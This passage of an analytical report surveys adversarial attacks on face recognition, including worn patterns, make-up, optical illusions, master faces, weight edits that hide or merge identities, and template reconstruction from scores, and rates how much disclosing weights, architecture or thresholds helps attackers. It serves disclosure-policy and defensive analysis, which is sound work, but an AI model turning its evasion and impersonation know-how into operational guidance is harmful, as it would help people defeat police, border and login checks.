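Physical tests of white-box attacks on recent models are much harder to find. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people wore bold patterns on their faces, two optimised and one random for comparison. The optimised patterns remained fairly effective against models based on FaceNet, a design from 2015, and against models trained on synthetic faces. More generally, they moved the typical similarity score towards the threshold, a weaker result than moving it past. Several participants said Face ID would not unlock their iPhones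 while they wore a pattern. This is weak evidence that optimisation helped, because a phone might also reject a face covered in arbitrary stripes. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes another physical trial, with ten people, but its attack relied on queries to a model instead of the model's weights.

*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide from face recognition, reports that anti-spoofing software can detect flat patterned accessories and that these accessories work less well against commercial systems. This may be partly because researchers seldom have a commercial model's weights and must design the pattern on another model. So it isn't clear how well a worn pattern would work against a current commercial model if the attacker did have its weights. The digital results suggest that such a model would be vulnerable, but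 they don't measure how much of the effect would survive printing, movement and a real camera.

The digital results apply directly when an attacker controls the image file, for example by uploading a photograph with an online application or by bypassing the camera and feeding an image into the software. The attacker doesn't have to print anything or hold a pose, and can spread faint changes over the whole face that an official looking at the picture would be unlikely to see.

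### From the laboratory to the checkpoint

The eyeglass studies counted an evasion as successful when the model ranked someone else first. That might not get a wanted man past a police camera, because he has to score below the threshold against everyone on the watchlist. In the 2019 physical test, the models gave the wearer's true identity an average probability of at most 40%, well below the thresholds, so the wearer would probably not have been matched to himself. The researchers did not report how often he would have been confidently matched to someone else.

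The small number of people in the tests affects impersonation as well. In the near-infrared study's digital tests on one type of model, the success rate fell from 99% with ten people in the database to 95% with 100 and 91% with about 360. An impersonator has to resemble his target more than he resembles anyone else in the database. A passport gate compares him with only one photograph, so he just has to meet the threshold for a match. But operators set much stricter thresholds than the researchers did. The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight implied a false match rate of around one in a hundred million, which is too low to check with a few hundred photographs.

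Being photographed repeatedly makes it harder to evade recognition but easier to impersonate someone, so a success rate per photograph doesn't give an attacker's overall chance of success. A street camera may capture a passer-by many times, and one good frame could be enough to raise an alert. If each frame were an independent test, a man with a 97% chance of evading recognition in any one frame would have only a 54% chance of evading it in all of 20. An impersonator needs only one success, so even a 16% chance per photograph would give him a 58% chance over five. Successive frames are far from independent, so the true figures will be less extreme, but more photographs will still tend to favor the impersonator over the evader. Sharif and colleagues similarly thought that even their weakest impersonations might suffice against an access system that allowed unlimited attempts.

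Passport gates come closest to the laboratory conditions, because the traveller stands still, faces the camera and keeps a neutral expression. But staff there can ask people to take their glasses off. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, dismiss many worn attacks for border crossings because they "look weird". On a high street nobody objects to glasses, but the distance, angle and light vary far more than they did in the tests. An attacker wearing a pattern probably has the best chance at an unattended check, such as a door or an online login, where the user faces the camera at close range.

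Many such checks include presentation attack detection, which none of the eyeglass studies tested. The recognition model's weights can help an attacker get a match, but not get past the detector. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) includes knowledge of the defences in its definition of a white-box attack.

If the attacker had the detector's weights too, he could optimise his pattern against both models. In the 2019 study, researchers trained a detector to spot digitally altered images, and it made no errors in their initial test. When they then optimised their digital attacks against the detector as well, the attacks on the VGG models succeeded about as often as before, although the glasses looked less natural. The detector looked for traces of digital alteration, not objects in front of a camera, so the result may not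 carry over to presentation attack detection. But it is a good reason to consider the two sets of weights separately when deciding what to disclose.

### Reading a model and altering it

All these attackers change only the image the model receives. Zehavi and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker changes the model itself, so that an accomplice can walk up to the camera without a disguise.

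The attack relies on the fact that one person's templates all point in roughly the same direction. By editing weights in the last layer, an attacker can remove that direction from the templates the model produces. The person's templates then contain only the small differences between photographs, so two pictures of that person no longer match. To make two different people match, the attacker instead removes the direction in which their templates differ. Other people's templates hardly change, because in a space of several hundred dimensions they have only a small component along the removed direction.

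The researchers tried this on FaceNet. After they edited the model to hide a particular celebrity, it failed to match two photographs of that person 97% to 98% of the time, across ten celebrities. After another edit, it accepted photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98% of the time. Its accuracy on everyone else fell by at most about 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the tampering. In attacks on randomly chosen pairs of people, a stricter threshold, set using a test set of look-alikes, reduced the rate of false matches from 95% to 77%.

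In a blog post titled *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) called this "a weird attack" and observed that the attacker has access to the system's internals. The attacker must be able to read the weights to prepare the edit, and he needs write access to the operator's system to install the altered version. Publishing the weights lets anyone read them but doesn't give anyone that write access. A person who downloads a police force's model and edits it changes only his own copy, and the cameras keep using the original.

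The realistic danger is tampering in the supply chain. Zehavi and colleagues imagine an attacker who downloads a public model, edits it and uploads the result as an improved version, hoping somebody will install it. A dishonest employee of the supplier could do similar damage to a model that had never been public. In both cases, the operator can protect itself by controlling who can change the model and checking that the installed file is identical to the one it approved. Outsiders who can read the weights might even help find tampering. The basic edit leaves a mathematical trace in the last layer that the researchers could detect, although they also devised a version that avoids leaving it.

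## How much can an attacker do with no access to the model?

An attacker who can't see inside a face recognition model can practise on a different one. If he can see the target system's scores, he can also use them to gradually improve the pattern he uses to fool it. Both methods have helped people evade open-source models on camera. There is much less evidence that they let someone pass as a specific other person, and nobody appears to have published a test of either method against a police or border system.

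### Practising on a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the surrogate can be any public model whose weights the attacker can download. Patterns transfer because face recognition models learn to depend on similar features, even when different companies train them. A change that disturbs those features in one model is likely to disturb them in another.

The models don't have to be very similar. Let g be the surrogate's gradient and h the target's, and suppose the attacker changes an image by a total amount r in the direction of g. For small changes,

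change in the target's score ≈ r ‖h‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between g and h. If he had the target's weights, he could make cos θ equal to 1. For a random change to an image of 224 by 224 pixels, cos θ is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. Suppose that cos θ for the surrogate is 0.1, a value chosen purely for illustration. The borrowed pattern then has a tenth of the effect of one calculated on the target, but nearly 40 times the effect of a random one. The attacker can make up some of the difference with a stronger pattern. He can also use several surrogates at once, so that the pattern depends less on the quirks of any one of them.

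An attacker can prepare a transfer attack using free public models, without any contact with the target. But he gets no feedback while he prepares, so he finds out whether the pattern works only when he uses it.

Some published success rates for transfer are also too high. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined 13 methods of altering photographs so that face recognition software can't match them to the person. Real systems find, align and crop the face before the model processes it. None of the post-2021 methods whose tests the researchers could read had included alignment. When the researchers added it, the success rate of a standard transfer attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. On three modern models, the same altered photographs lost 90% to 98% of their measured effect.

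One attack that the team had developed earlier held up better, with its success rate falling only from 92.9% to 86.0% in the main test. Recalculating the patterns with alignment included also restored much of the loss, adding 24 to 58 percentage points on the modern models and a commercial system. The usual alignment method is public, so an attacker could do the same. However, these attacks changed photographs digitally and were aimed at evasion. For impersonation, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that many papers had copied thresholds that were too lenient for the way they processed images. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two published success rates.

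### Following the scores

In a query attack, the attacker submits an image, notes the similarity score, changes the image slightly and tries again. He keeps the changes that move the score in the right direction. He doesn't need a gradient, because he can see small improvements in the score long before the system's decision changes.

The main difficulty is the number of queries required. Testing every number in a 224 by 224 image separately would take about 150,000 queries for a single step. Attackers reduce this by searching only among simple patterns. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* reports using 10,000 to 20,000 queries to design a patch for the forehead. According to the paper, Microsoft's face recognition service allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and ten a second by default on paid ones. At those rates, 10,000 queries would take over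 eight hours on the free tier and about 17 minutes on a paid one.

A passport gate opens or stays shut, without displaying a score. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and an impersonator's pattern raises his score from 0.1 to 0.3. The gate still stays shut, so he can't tell that he has made progress. If each attempt took ten seconds, 10,000 attempts would take nearly 28 hours, not counting the time to make a new pattern for each. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that most known attacks become infeasible when the attacker gets only a limited number of accept-or-reject answers.

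Someone trying to evade a police watchlist learns even less. If officers don't stop him, the pattern may have worked, or the officers may have ignored an alert, or he may not have been on the list. If they do stop him, he can't continue testing.

An attacker can get around these limits by combining the two methods. They can develop a pattern by running thousands of queries on a model they have or rent, then take the pattern to the checkpoint and rely on it also fooling the model there.

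### Evading recognition with a worn pattern

The forehead patch is an example of this combination. The researchers designed it using only the similarity scores from ArcFace, a widely used open-source model, and then tested it on FaceNet and SphereFace, which they had not used in the design. The search lowered the wearer's similarity to himself and had no target person, so the study demonstrated evasion but not impersonation.

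The table gives the share of digital comparisons in which each covering stopped the model from matching two photographs of the same person.

| Covering on the forehead | ArcFace (queried) | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Patch designed with ArcFace's scores | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

On ArcFace, nearly all the effect came from the search. On FaceNet, a picture of a stranger's forehead worked 68% of the time, and the designed patch added only 18 percentage points. The high success rate on FaceNet therefore partly reflects how easily this older model makes errors.

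Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The researchers reported no matching trial with a plain patch, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from covering the forehead. They acknowledge that the patch is conspicuous and that they didn't test commercial systems or transformers, a newer type of network.

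The face-painting trial in *Adversarial Camouflage* did include transformers. *Adversarial Camouflage* assumed that an evader would not know the police's or a shop's model, but would have full access to others. The patterns were calculated with the weights of four models and tested on ten. With unpainted faces, the models were on average 99.5% accurate at recognising two photographs as the same person. A random pattern reduced this to 94.9%, and the most effective calculated pattern reduced it to 80.2%.

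The researchers had calculated that pattern using a transformer called TransFace, which still recognised the painted volunteers with 90.7% accuracy. Two versions of FaceNet fell to 55.3% and 48.7%, although neither had been used to calculate the pattern. Several of the larger models stayed above 90%. In this trial, the robustness of the target mattered more than whether the attacker had its weights.

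The team chose its patterns after trying candidates on all ten models in simulation, whereas a real evader couldn't try his on the target model. The simulation also greatly overstated how much the paint reduced accuracy. The best pattern reduced average accuracy to 26.2% on photographs that an image generator had edited to add the paint, compared with 80.2% on real painted faces.

### Passing as someone else

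Without access, the attacker can't calculate where the target's template lies, which makes impersonation even harder. The best-known attempt, *ImU* (An, Yao and colleagues, 2023), tested make-up against ten models and two commercial services.

Six of the ten models were classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of people. The researchers attacked these by querying them, and their digitally altered photographs succeeded over 90% of the time on five of the six. But photographs designed for one classifier seldom worked on another. The other four models compared templates, as passport gates do. For these the researchers used transfer, with three of the models as surrogates for the fourth. This did better than an earlier make-up attack.

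The high success rates on the classifiers also depended on the choice of target. In the main experiments, each attacker tried to impersonate people chosen from the 20 he already most resembled, according to the model. When the researchers extended the choice to everyone the models could recognize, the average success rate fell to about 44%.

One of the commercial services was Clarifai, which let customers train their own classifiers. An and colleagues trained one on photographs of eight people and queried it to design the make-up. In one example, its confidence that the attacker was the target rose from under 4% in his ordinary photographs to between 92% and 98% in photographs of him wearing real make-up. However, a classifier that chooses among eight people is a far easier target than a system that has to distinguish thousands. For the other service, Face++, which compares two faces, the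 researchers plotted success across the full range of thresholds and did not single out the one a customer would use.

A more recent attack needs neither a surrogate nor scores. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) adapted a 19th-century stage illusion to superimpose a reflection of the target's face on the attacker's own. They tested it on five open-source models, using pictures of 100 people and 8,482 sampled video frames. The table gives the share of frames that each model accepted as the target or as an uninvolved person, at two false match rates.

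| Model | Target, at 1% | Third person, at 1% | Target, at 5% | Third person, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 0.4% | 6.1% | 20.4% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 25.3% |
| MagFace | 0% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka emphasise that ArcFace accepted nearly a third of the frames at the looser setting, but it matched most of them to somebody other than the target. Such a match might get an intruder into a building where any enrolled face opens the door, but it wouldn't help him use a particular person's passport.

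The false match rate is only a rough baseline, because the researchers set the thresholds using other collections of faces. At a rate of 5%, a stranger with no equipment would match a given target about 5% of the time, so 9.3% is less than double chance. At 1%, the illusion did about seven times as well as chance on buffalo_l, the model most vulnerable to targeted impersonation at that setting. Both settings are far more lenient than the rate of around one in a hundred million implied by the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight. The researchers say that a much stricter setting might require a stronger reflection than their equipment could produce.

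The "attackers" were photographs on a laptop screen, not living people, and the researchers filmed the screen with the reflection on top. This matters for their claim that the illusion also defeats presentation attack detection. Three detectors accepted 80% to 96% of the frames with a strong reflection as live faces, but they had also accepted 90% to 95% of the frames with no reflection. Those frames showed a face on a screen, which such a detector should catch. The best products in NIST's test missed under 1% of photographs and screens.

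### Faces that match many people

All these impersonators were targeting a specific person. An attacker who doesn't care whose account they get into could instead look for a master face, a single face that matches many enrolled people.

Master faces are possible because the false match rate is an average. An ordinary face matches roughly that share of people on average, so some faces must match more. Templates are not spread evenly through the space, and a face whose template falls in a crowded region will match more people than one in an empty region. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, proposed that this crowding explains the master faces they had found. Those faces generally still matched the wrong people in simulated presentation attacks.

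*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), which attracted public attention, used software to generate realistic faces and repeatedly altered them to match more people. It tested three face recognition models on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs. In some cases, one face matched over 20% of the people in the collection. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Using “Master Faces” to Bypass Face-Recognition Authenticating Systems* (2021), fewer than ten faces could match over 40% of the population. One of the blog's readers cited an article in The Register, which objected that the collection's lack of diversity made it easier for one face to match many people.

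An extended version of the work, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), covered six models that use ordinary photographs and two that use three-dimensional scans. One three-dimensional face matched over 32% of the people in a collection of scans.

Other researchers got much weaker results when they changed the model. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) criticised the earlier experiments for relying on older models and small test collections. In its tests, a master face made on one model did about as well on another as an ordinary stranger's face. The researchers expected future systems to be even less vulnerable, because developers are trying to make models work equally well for everyone, which should leave fewer crowded regions. Paik and colleagues report that several follow-up studies also found no advantage over chance on modern models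 under realistic conditions.

Paik and colleagues then found a way to restore some of the advantage. Many organisations rent face recognition from a large provider such as Amazon, and an attacker can often find out which one. He can then buy access to the same service and obtain scores for pairs of his own photographs. With enough scores, he can work out where the model's templates lie relative to one another, much as someone can draw a map from a table of distances between towns without knowing which way is north. If the columns of A are the templates, the scores give him AᵀA, which determines A apart from a rotation or reflection. He doesn't need the orientation, because rotating or reflecting all the templates together doesn't change which regions are crowded. He looks for a small set of points that together match as many people as possible, and generates faces to fit them.

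The researchers tested this on open-source models and on systems based on Amazon's Rekognition service. They allowed 5 to 30 attempts and spent at most $100 on queries. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the attack succeeded 2.0 to 8.2 times as often as an ordinary stranger would with the same number of attempts. At one in 100,000, it succeeded 1.8 to 9.5 times as often.

The absolute chances are still small. At the stricter rate, a stranger with 30 attempts has a chance of

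1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰ ≈ 0.03%

Even if the largest improvement applied to all 30 attempts, the attacker would get into a given account only about once in 350 runs of the 30-attempt procedure. That is little use against one chosen person, but it could be worthwhile for a fraudster who can try thousands of accounts online. He would also have to get past any presentation attack detector, since he has only images of these faces. The attacker doesn't need the model's internals, but he does need some access, namely the supplier's name (rung 2 of the disclosure ladder) and a form of the test access on rung 7.

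### Commercial and government systems

These attacks can work on commercial models. The evidence comes from the Clarifai classifier, the comparisons on Face++, the master faces on Amazon's service and the altered photographs on the commercial system that Parlayıcı and colleagues tested. In each case, though, the researchers submitted images to a service and did not have to get past a guard at a checkpoint.

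No one appears to have published a test of a transfer or query attack on a government system. There are no published results for the forehead patch, the face paint or the optical illusion against the Corsight software used on British streets, the Cognitec algorithm used with the Police National Database, or a working passport gate.

Results on open-source models probably overstate how easy impersonation is and understate how easy evasion is. Government systems usually need stricter thresholds than those in the experiments. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder, but it makes evasion easier because a smaller drop in the score is enough to prevent a match. *Adversarial Camouflage* suggests that its patterns might also work better in searches of very large databases, where people are harder to tell apart. But the larger models in its trial resisted the patterns well, and a good commercial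 model may do so too.

Even if the patterns did transfer, an evader might not need them. *Adversarial Camouflage* concedes that in most situations covering the face would be simpler and give stronger anonymity.

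## Which details help an attacker most?

The weights help an attacker most, and the exact architecture can help a lot. Knowing the training data has added little in tests so far. Researchers have to run the same attack with and without a detail to measure how much it adds.

### Architecture and training data

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, made this comparison on five open-source models: VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace. They adapted each model to recognise 100 people, then attacked it with four levels of knowledge. One attacker knew nothing about the model, one had only its training photographs, one knew only its architecture, and one had both. Attackers who lacked either item practised on substitute models.

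The researchers assumed that an attacker with both the training photographs and the architecture could rebuild the model, so they gave this attacker full white-box access. But training involves random choices, so two runs with the same photographs and architecture usually end with different weights. The last column of the table below therefore shows how much the weights themselves help an attacker.

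The four kinds of attack were faint changes to the whole image, patterned glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask with a coloured grid. Software drew the objects onto photographs, and nobody wore them. The table shows the share of evasion attempts that succeeded, averaged over the five models.

| Simulated attack | No knowledge | Training data | Architecture | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
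| Faint changes to the whole image | 75.6% | 78.8% | 91.4% | 97.8% |
| Glasses | 10.8% | 13.0% | 54.8% | 99.2% |
| Stickers | 2.2% | 2.6% | 39.6% | 97.4% |
| Face mask | 27.6% | 35.8% | 67.6% | 99.6% |

Knowing the training data raised the success rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Knowing the architecture raised it by 37 to 44 points for the three objects, but by only 16 for the faint changes, which already worked three times in four without that knowledge. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between models. Knowing the architecture raised the success rate of stickers from 1% to 92% on FaceNet, but only from 4% to 8% on the largest ArcFace model.

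The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between the two items. The researchers started each 100-person model from a published model with the same architecture, rather than training it from scratch, and they appear to have built the surrogates in the same way. If so, the attacker who "knew the architecture" also had the target's starting weights. The attacker without the training data practised on other photographs of the same 100 people, so he was missing very little.

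*FACESEC* also describes a test that avoids both problems, on models that compare templates, as passport gates do. Faint changes designed on a FaceNet surrogate fooled a FaceNet target trained on different photographs 94% of the time. Between ArcFace models of different sizes, trained on the same photographs, the rate was only around 50%. This also suggests that architecture matters more than the training photographs, although some of the gap may be because FaceNet was generally the easiest model to fool.

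Disclosure could also help less against these models, because an attacker with no knowledge already succeeded more often. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, that attacker's simulated glasses evaded VGGFace 79% of the time and FaceNet 54% of the time, so perfect knowledge could have added at most 21 and 46 percentage points, respectively.

Impersonation depended much more on access to the model. On the 100-person versions of VGGFace and FaceNet, the three objects succeeded in 0% or 1% of attempts when the attacker knew nothing about the model. When the attacker knew the architecture, they succeeded in at most 3% of attempts on VGGFace and 21% to 28% on FaceNet. With full access, they succeeded in at least 95% on both. On the models that compared templates, objects designed using a surrogate model mostly succeeded in less than 10% of attempts.

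A more skilful attacker can make up for some missing knowledge. Combining several surrogates instead of using one improved the transfer of faint changes to FaceNet by 31%. The attackers who didn't know the architecture always combined several, while the attackers who knew it used only one. That probably explains why, on the middle-sized ArcFace model, faint changes succeeded less often for attackers who knew the architecture (81%) than for those who didn't (87%).

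In these tests, "architecture" meant the exact design of the network. All five models were convolutional neural networks, so an attacker who learned only that fact would have been no better off than one who knew nothing. The tests therefore give no reason to withhold the general type of model, which the British government's transparency template asks for, but they do give a reason to think before publishing a layer-by-layer specification or the name of a public model the supplier started from.

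### Face detection and resizing

The same level of disclosure includes preprocessing, the steps that prepare a photograph for the model. In the earlier tests of transfer, adding the alignment step greatly weakened some attacks. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps an attacker to know which software finds and crops the face and how the system resizes the result.

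In one study, the attacker had full access to the recognition model, a version of ArcFace, but sometimes designed his changes for a different face detector from the one the system used. The researchers altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities using three evasion methods and tried every pairing of seven detectors. Nearly every attempt succeeded when the attacker's detector matched the system's, but the success rate fell to 22% in the worst mismatches.

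Most mismatches lowered the success rate far less. Averaged over all the mismatched pairings and all three methods, the attacks still succeeded about 83% of the time, so knowing the detector raised the success rate by about 17 percentage points. Several popular detectors crop faces in nearly the same way, and patterns designed for one of them worked almost perfectly with another. The resizing method made little difference.

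An attacker who doesn't know which detector the target uses can design his pattern to work against several at once. For one method, this raised the success rate against an unfamiliar detector from 66% to 90%, so knowing the detector added 10 percentage points instead of 34. However, the attacker's practice detectors came from the same software library as the target's, so he may have practised on the target's own detector. A supplier's private detector might be harder to prepare for.

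The attacker's changes to a photograph can also affect where the detector crops it. In the main tests, the researchers kept the crop from the original photograph. When they reran the detector on the altered photographs, the crop shifted slightly, and the similarity score under the strongest method rose from −0.58 to −0.30. That score is still very low, but the rise means that even an attacker who knows every component loses some of the effect he calculated.

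Croft and colleagues tested only evasion, at a lenient false match rate of 5%. A stricter threshold would make evasion easier whether or not the attacker used the right detector, so knowing the detector would probably help less. For impersonation, a stricter threshold would probably make knowing the detector more useful, because even a small loss of precision could leave the score too low to match.

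### When another check stands in the way

Some systems update a user's stored template after each successful login, to keep up with ageing or a new beard. An attacker can exploit this by presenting a series of altered faces, each close enough for the system to accept and each a little more like his own, until the system accepts his ordinary face. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, found that the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases when the attacker knew the network and in around 15% when he had to use surrogate networks. The attack wouldn't work on a passport gate that always compares the traveller with the photograph in the passport.

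Full access was worth about 55 points in that study, but the gain in a real system also depends on the other defences. Let p₁ be the attacker's chance of fooling the model with access and p₀ his chance without it. If a separate check, such as presentation attack detection, stops a share c₁ of the first kind of attack and c₀ of the second, then

gain from access = p₁(1 − c₁) − p₀(1 − c₀)

Suppose, for illustration, that the check stops 90% of both kinds. The attacker succeeds 7% of the time with access and 1.5% without it, so access adds 5.5 percentage points instead of 55. Access still makes him almost five times as likely to succeed. Whether the operator should worry more about the ratio or the difference depends on how many people are likely to try.

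The check may stop a larger share of attacks made without the weights, because those attacks often need a stronger pattern, which is easier to spot. If it stopped 90% of them but only 80% of attacks made with the weights, the success rates would be 1.5% and 14%, and the gain from having the weights would be 12.5 points. Requiring several presentations would also make attacks harder. If the check examined each altered face separately, and an attacker had to get three in a row past it with a 10% chance each time, he would succeed once in 1,000 tries.

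### Stored templates

A stolen template is far more useful to an impersonator than a description of the model that produced it. He can't read a face from the numbers directly, but he can train a second network, G, to turn templates back into pictures. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space*, trained theirs to control an existing generator of realistic faces. In simplified form, the aim is to

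choose G to minimise the average of ‖I − G(x)‖² + ‖F(I) − F(G(x))‖²

where I is a photograph, x is its template and F is a recognition model. The first term measures how much the reconstructed picture differs from the original, and the second how much their templates differ. The second term is where the weights help, because the attacker needs them to calculate how a change in the picture would change its template. If he doesn't have the target's weights, he can use a surrogate for F.

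The table gives the share of reconstructed faces that the original system accepted as the person whose template had leaked, at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

| Model that produced the template | Test photographs | With the weights | Without the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | MOBIO | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ArcFace | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 86.8% | 77.2% |
| ElasticFace | MOBIO | 87.6% | 89.1% |
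| ElasticFace | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 82.5% | 83.4% |

On average, the weights added only 4.5 points, and for ElasticFace the attacker did slightly better without them. He used ArcFace as the surrogate there, and it may be better than ElasticFace for training a reconstruction network. All the models in the experiment were trained on the same photographs, which probably made the surrogates more similar to their targets than they would be to a commercial model.

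The reconstructed faces also worked on other systems. Attacks on three further models succeeded 54% to 75% of the time for the MOBIO photographs and 28% to 67% of the time for the others. In these tests, the attacker had the weights of neither the system that leaked the template nor the target system. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel noticed that failed reconstructions tended to involve older people and people with dark skin.

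The attacker "without the weights" could still submit photographs to the model and receive their templates, which he needed to train his network. A passport gate doesn't return templates. The researchers also fed the reconstructed faces directly into the software, bypassing any camera or presentation attack detector.

Later work on reconstruction generally doesn't assume that the attacker has the weights. *LBFTI* (2026) assumes that the attacker doesn't know the architecture, the weights or the training method. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) allows the attacker only to submit images and receive templates, and *GMoE-FTI* (2026) aims to reconstruct faces even from the templates of models that weren't used to train its network. Encrypting or transforming the templates may not be enough, either. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*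 (2025) reports a high success rate against fuzzy extractors, which protect stored face data cryptographically.

These results are a reason to guard the database, not to withhold an explanation of the model. A reconstruction is at best a substitute for a photograph of the target, so it is of little use to an attacker who already has one. It mainly helps someone who has stolen a record and doesn't know what its owner looks like.

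### Scores and thresholds

An attacker can work out a template without stealing it if the system reports exact similarity scores. Suppose he submits a face with template xᵢ and the system compares it with an enrolled person's template y. If both have length 1, the score is

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ · y

A face recognition model represents each face as a vector. If an attacker submits a face and sees its similarity score with a target's face, the score fixes the position of the target's vector along one direction. The attacker can calculate the vectors of the submitted faces with a different model, because good models arrange faces in similar ways. With enough scores, he can estimate the target's vector and reconstruct a face from it.

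The attack in *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) needed 100 scores per person, while most earlier attacks needed thousands. The attacker knew nothing about the model, its threshold or the person enrolled. On Amazon's Rekognition service, 92.8% of the reconstructed faces scored above 99 out of 100, the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement. On open-source models, at a false match rate of one in a million, the success rate ranged from 33% to 89%.

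This is much stronger evidence of impersonation than the make-up and optical-illusion studies provided. But the attacker used digital images and could see a score after every submission, whereas a passport gate only opens or stays shut. As with stolen templates, an attacker gains little from this method if he already has a good photograph of his target.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much the weights would have helped an earlier version of the attack. Without them, the average similarity between the reconstructed face and the target was 0.33, and only about 0.2% of the faces passed a threshold set for one false match in a million. With the target's own weights, the average rose to 0.46. When the researchers also assumed a perfect reconstruction and chose better faces to submit, the average reached 0.64, and over 97% passed. The weights accounted for less than half of the possible improvement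 in average similarity. The team then improved the method and achieved its results on Amazon's service without the weights.

The threshold strongly affects whether an attack works, but an attacker doesn't need to know it. The earlier version of the attack succeeded 13.9% of the time on Amazon's service at a threshold of 90 and almost never at stricter settings. Whatever the threshold, the attacker tries to push the score as high as he can to impersonate someone, or as low as he can to evade recognition. The threshold doesn't appear in the formulas that Tong and colleagues or Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used to design their attacks, only in the scoring of the results.

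Knowing the threshold could help an attacker who can already see scores on the same scale. He could make his pattern only as strong as it needs to be, which would keep it less conspicuous, or decide that none of his possible accomplices looks enough like the passport photograph to be worth the risk. If a wanted man reads that the Metropolitan Police uses a threshold of 0.64 but can't see any scores, he still won't know whether his disguise would score 0.6 or 0.7.

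None of these experiments compared attackers who knew the threshold with attackers who didn't, so we don't know how much knowing it helps, if at all. The operating rules on the same rung could well be more useful than the threshold. Even without a model, an attacker can benefit from learning that a gate allows unlimited attempts or that its staff never ask people to remove their glasses.

### Explanations of single matches

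A heat map shows which parts of a face most affected a model's output. In their heat maps of reconstructed faces, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that the area around the eyes usually mattered most, while hair and the general shape of the face often mattered little. Croft and colleagues found that the map changes when a different detector crops the face. Neither team tested whether a map would help an attacker.

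A heat map would probably help an attacker choose where to put a pattern, but not what pattern to use. The gradient gives both the size and the direction of each pixel's effect, whereas a typical heat map shows only the size, averaged over broad regions. Without the direction, the attacker loses the advantage that a calculated pattern has over a random one. He can also make a heat map from a surrogate model, or guess that the eyes are important.

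More exact explanations could reveal more. In the simplest model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the gradient is the list of weights, so one exact gradient would let an attacker copy the whole model. A face recognition network is far more complicated, and its gradient changes from one image to the next, so the attacker would need a great many explanations. Coarse heat maps would reveal much less than exact gradients.

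An explanation might instead show the stored faces most similar to the one at the camera. This would expose other people's photographs, and it could also help a fraudster find a victim he resembles, with no calculation needed. Attackers in the make-up study by An and colleagues did much better when they chose targets they already resembled.

How often a person can ask for an explanation may matter more than what it contains. Someone who asks why a police camera flagged him might receive one score, for a photograph he didn't choose. Kim and colleagues needed 100 scores for the same enrolled person, using faces they had chosen for the purpose. An online service that explained every comparison on demand would in effect offer test access, the next level of access.

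### Measured gains on the disclosure ladder

The table gives each gain in percentage points over an attacker who lacks the item. "Not measured" means none of these experiments varied the item on its own. Most of the figures come from digital images, so they are better for comparing the items than for predicting results at a checkpoint.

| Item | Measured gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use, place and purpose | Not measured | |
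| 2. Vendor and version | Not measured | Could help an attacker rent the same model and so reach rung 7 |
| 3. Accuracy by group | Not measured | |
| 4. Threshold and operating rules | Not measured | Kim and colleagues' attacker reached 92.8% without knowing the threshold |
| 5. Training data | Small: 0 to 8 points | Evasion, averaged over five models (Tong and colleagues) |
| 5. Exact architecture | Medium to large: 16 to 44 points | Same test, which probably overstates the gain |
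| 5. Face detector | Usually small: 17 points on average, 78 at most | Evasion by an attacker who had the model's weights (Croft and colleagues) |
| 5. Resizing method | Close to zero | Same test |
| 6. Explanations of single matches | Not measured | |
| 7. Test images with exact scores | Large without a photograph of the target: from almost zero to 92.8% | Impersonation on Amazon's service (Kim and colleagues) |
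| 8. Weights, for calculated patterns | Large: 72 to 95 points for worn objects, 22 for faint changes | Evasion, averaged over five models (Tong and colleagues) |
| 8. Weights, for template poisoning | Large: about 55 points | Lovisotto and colleagues |
| 8. Weights, for reconstructing a face from a stolen template | Small: −1 to 10 points | Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel |

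## Does keeping the model secret protect it?

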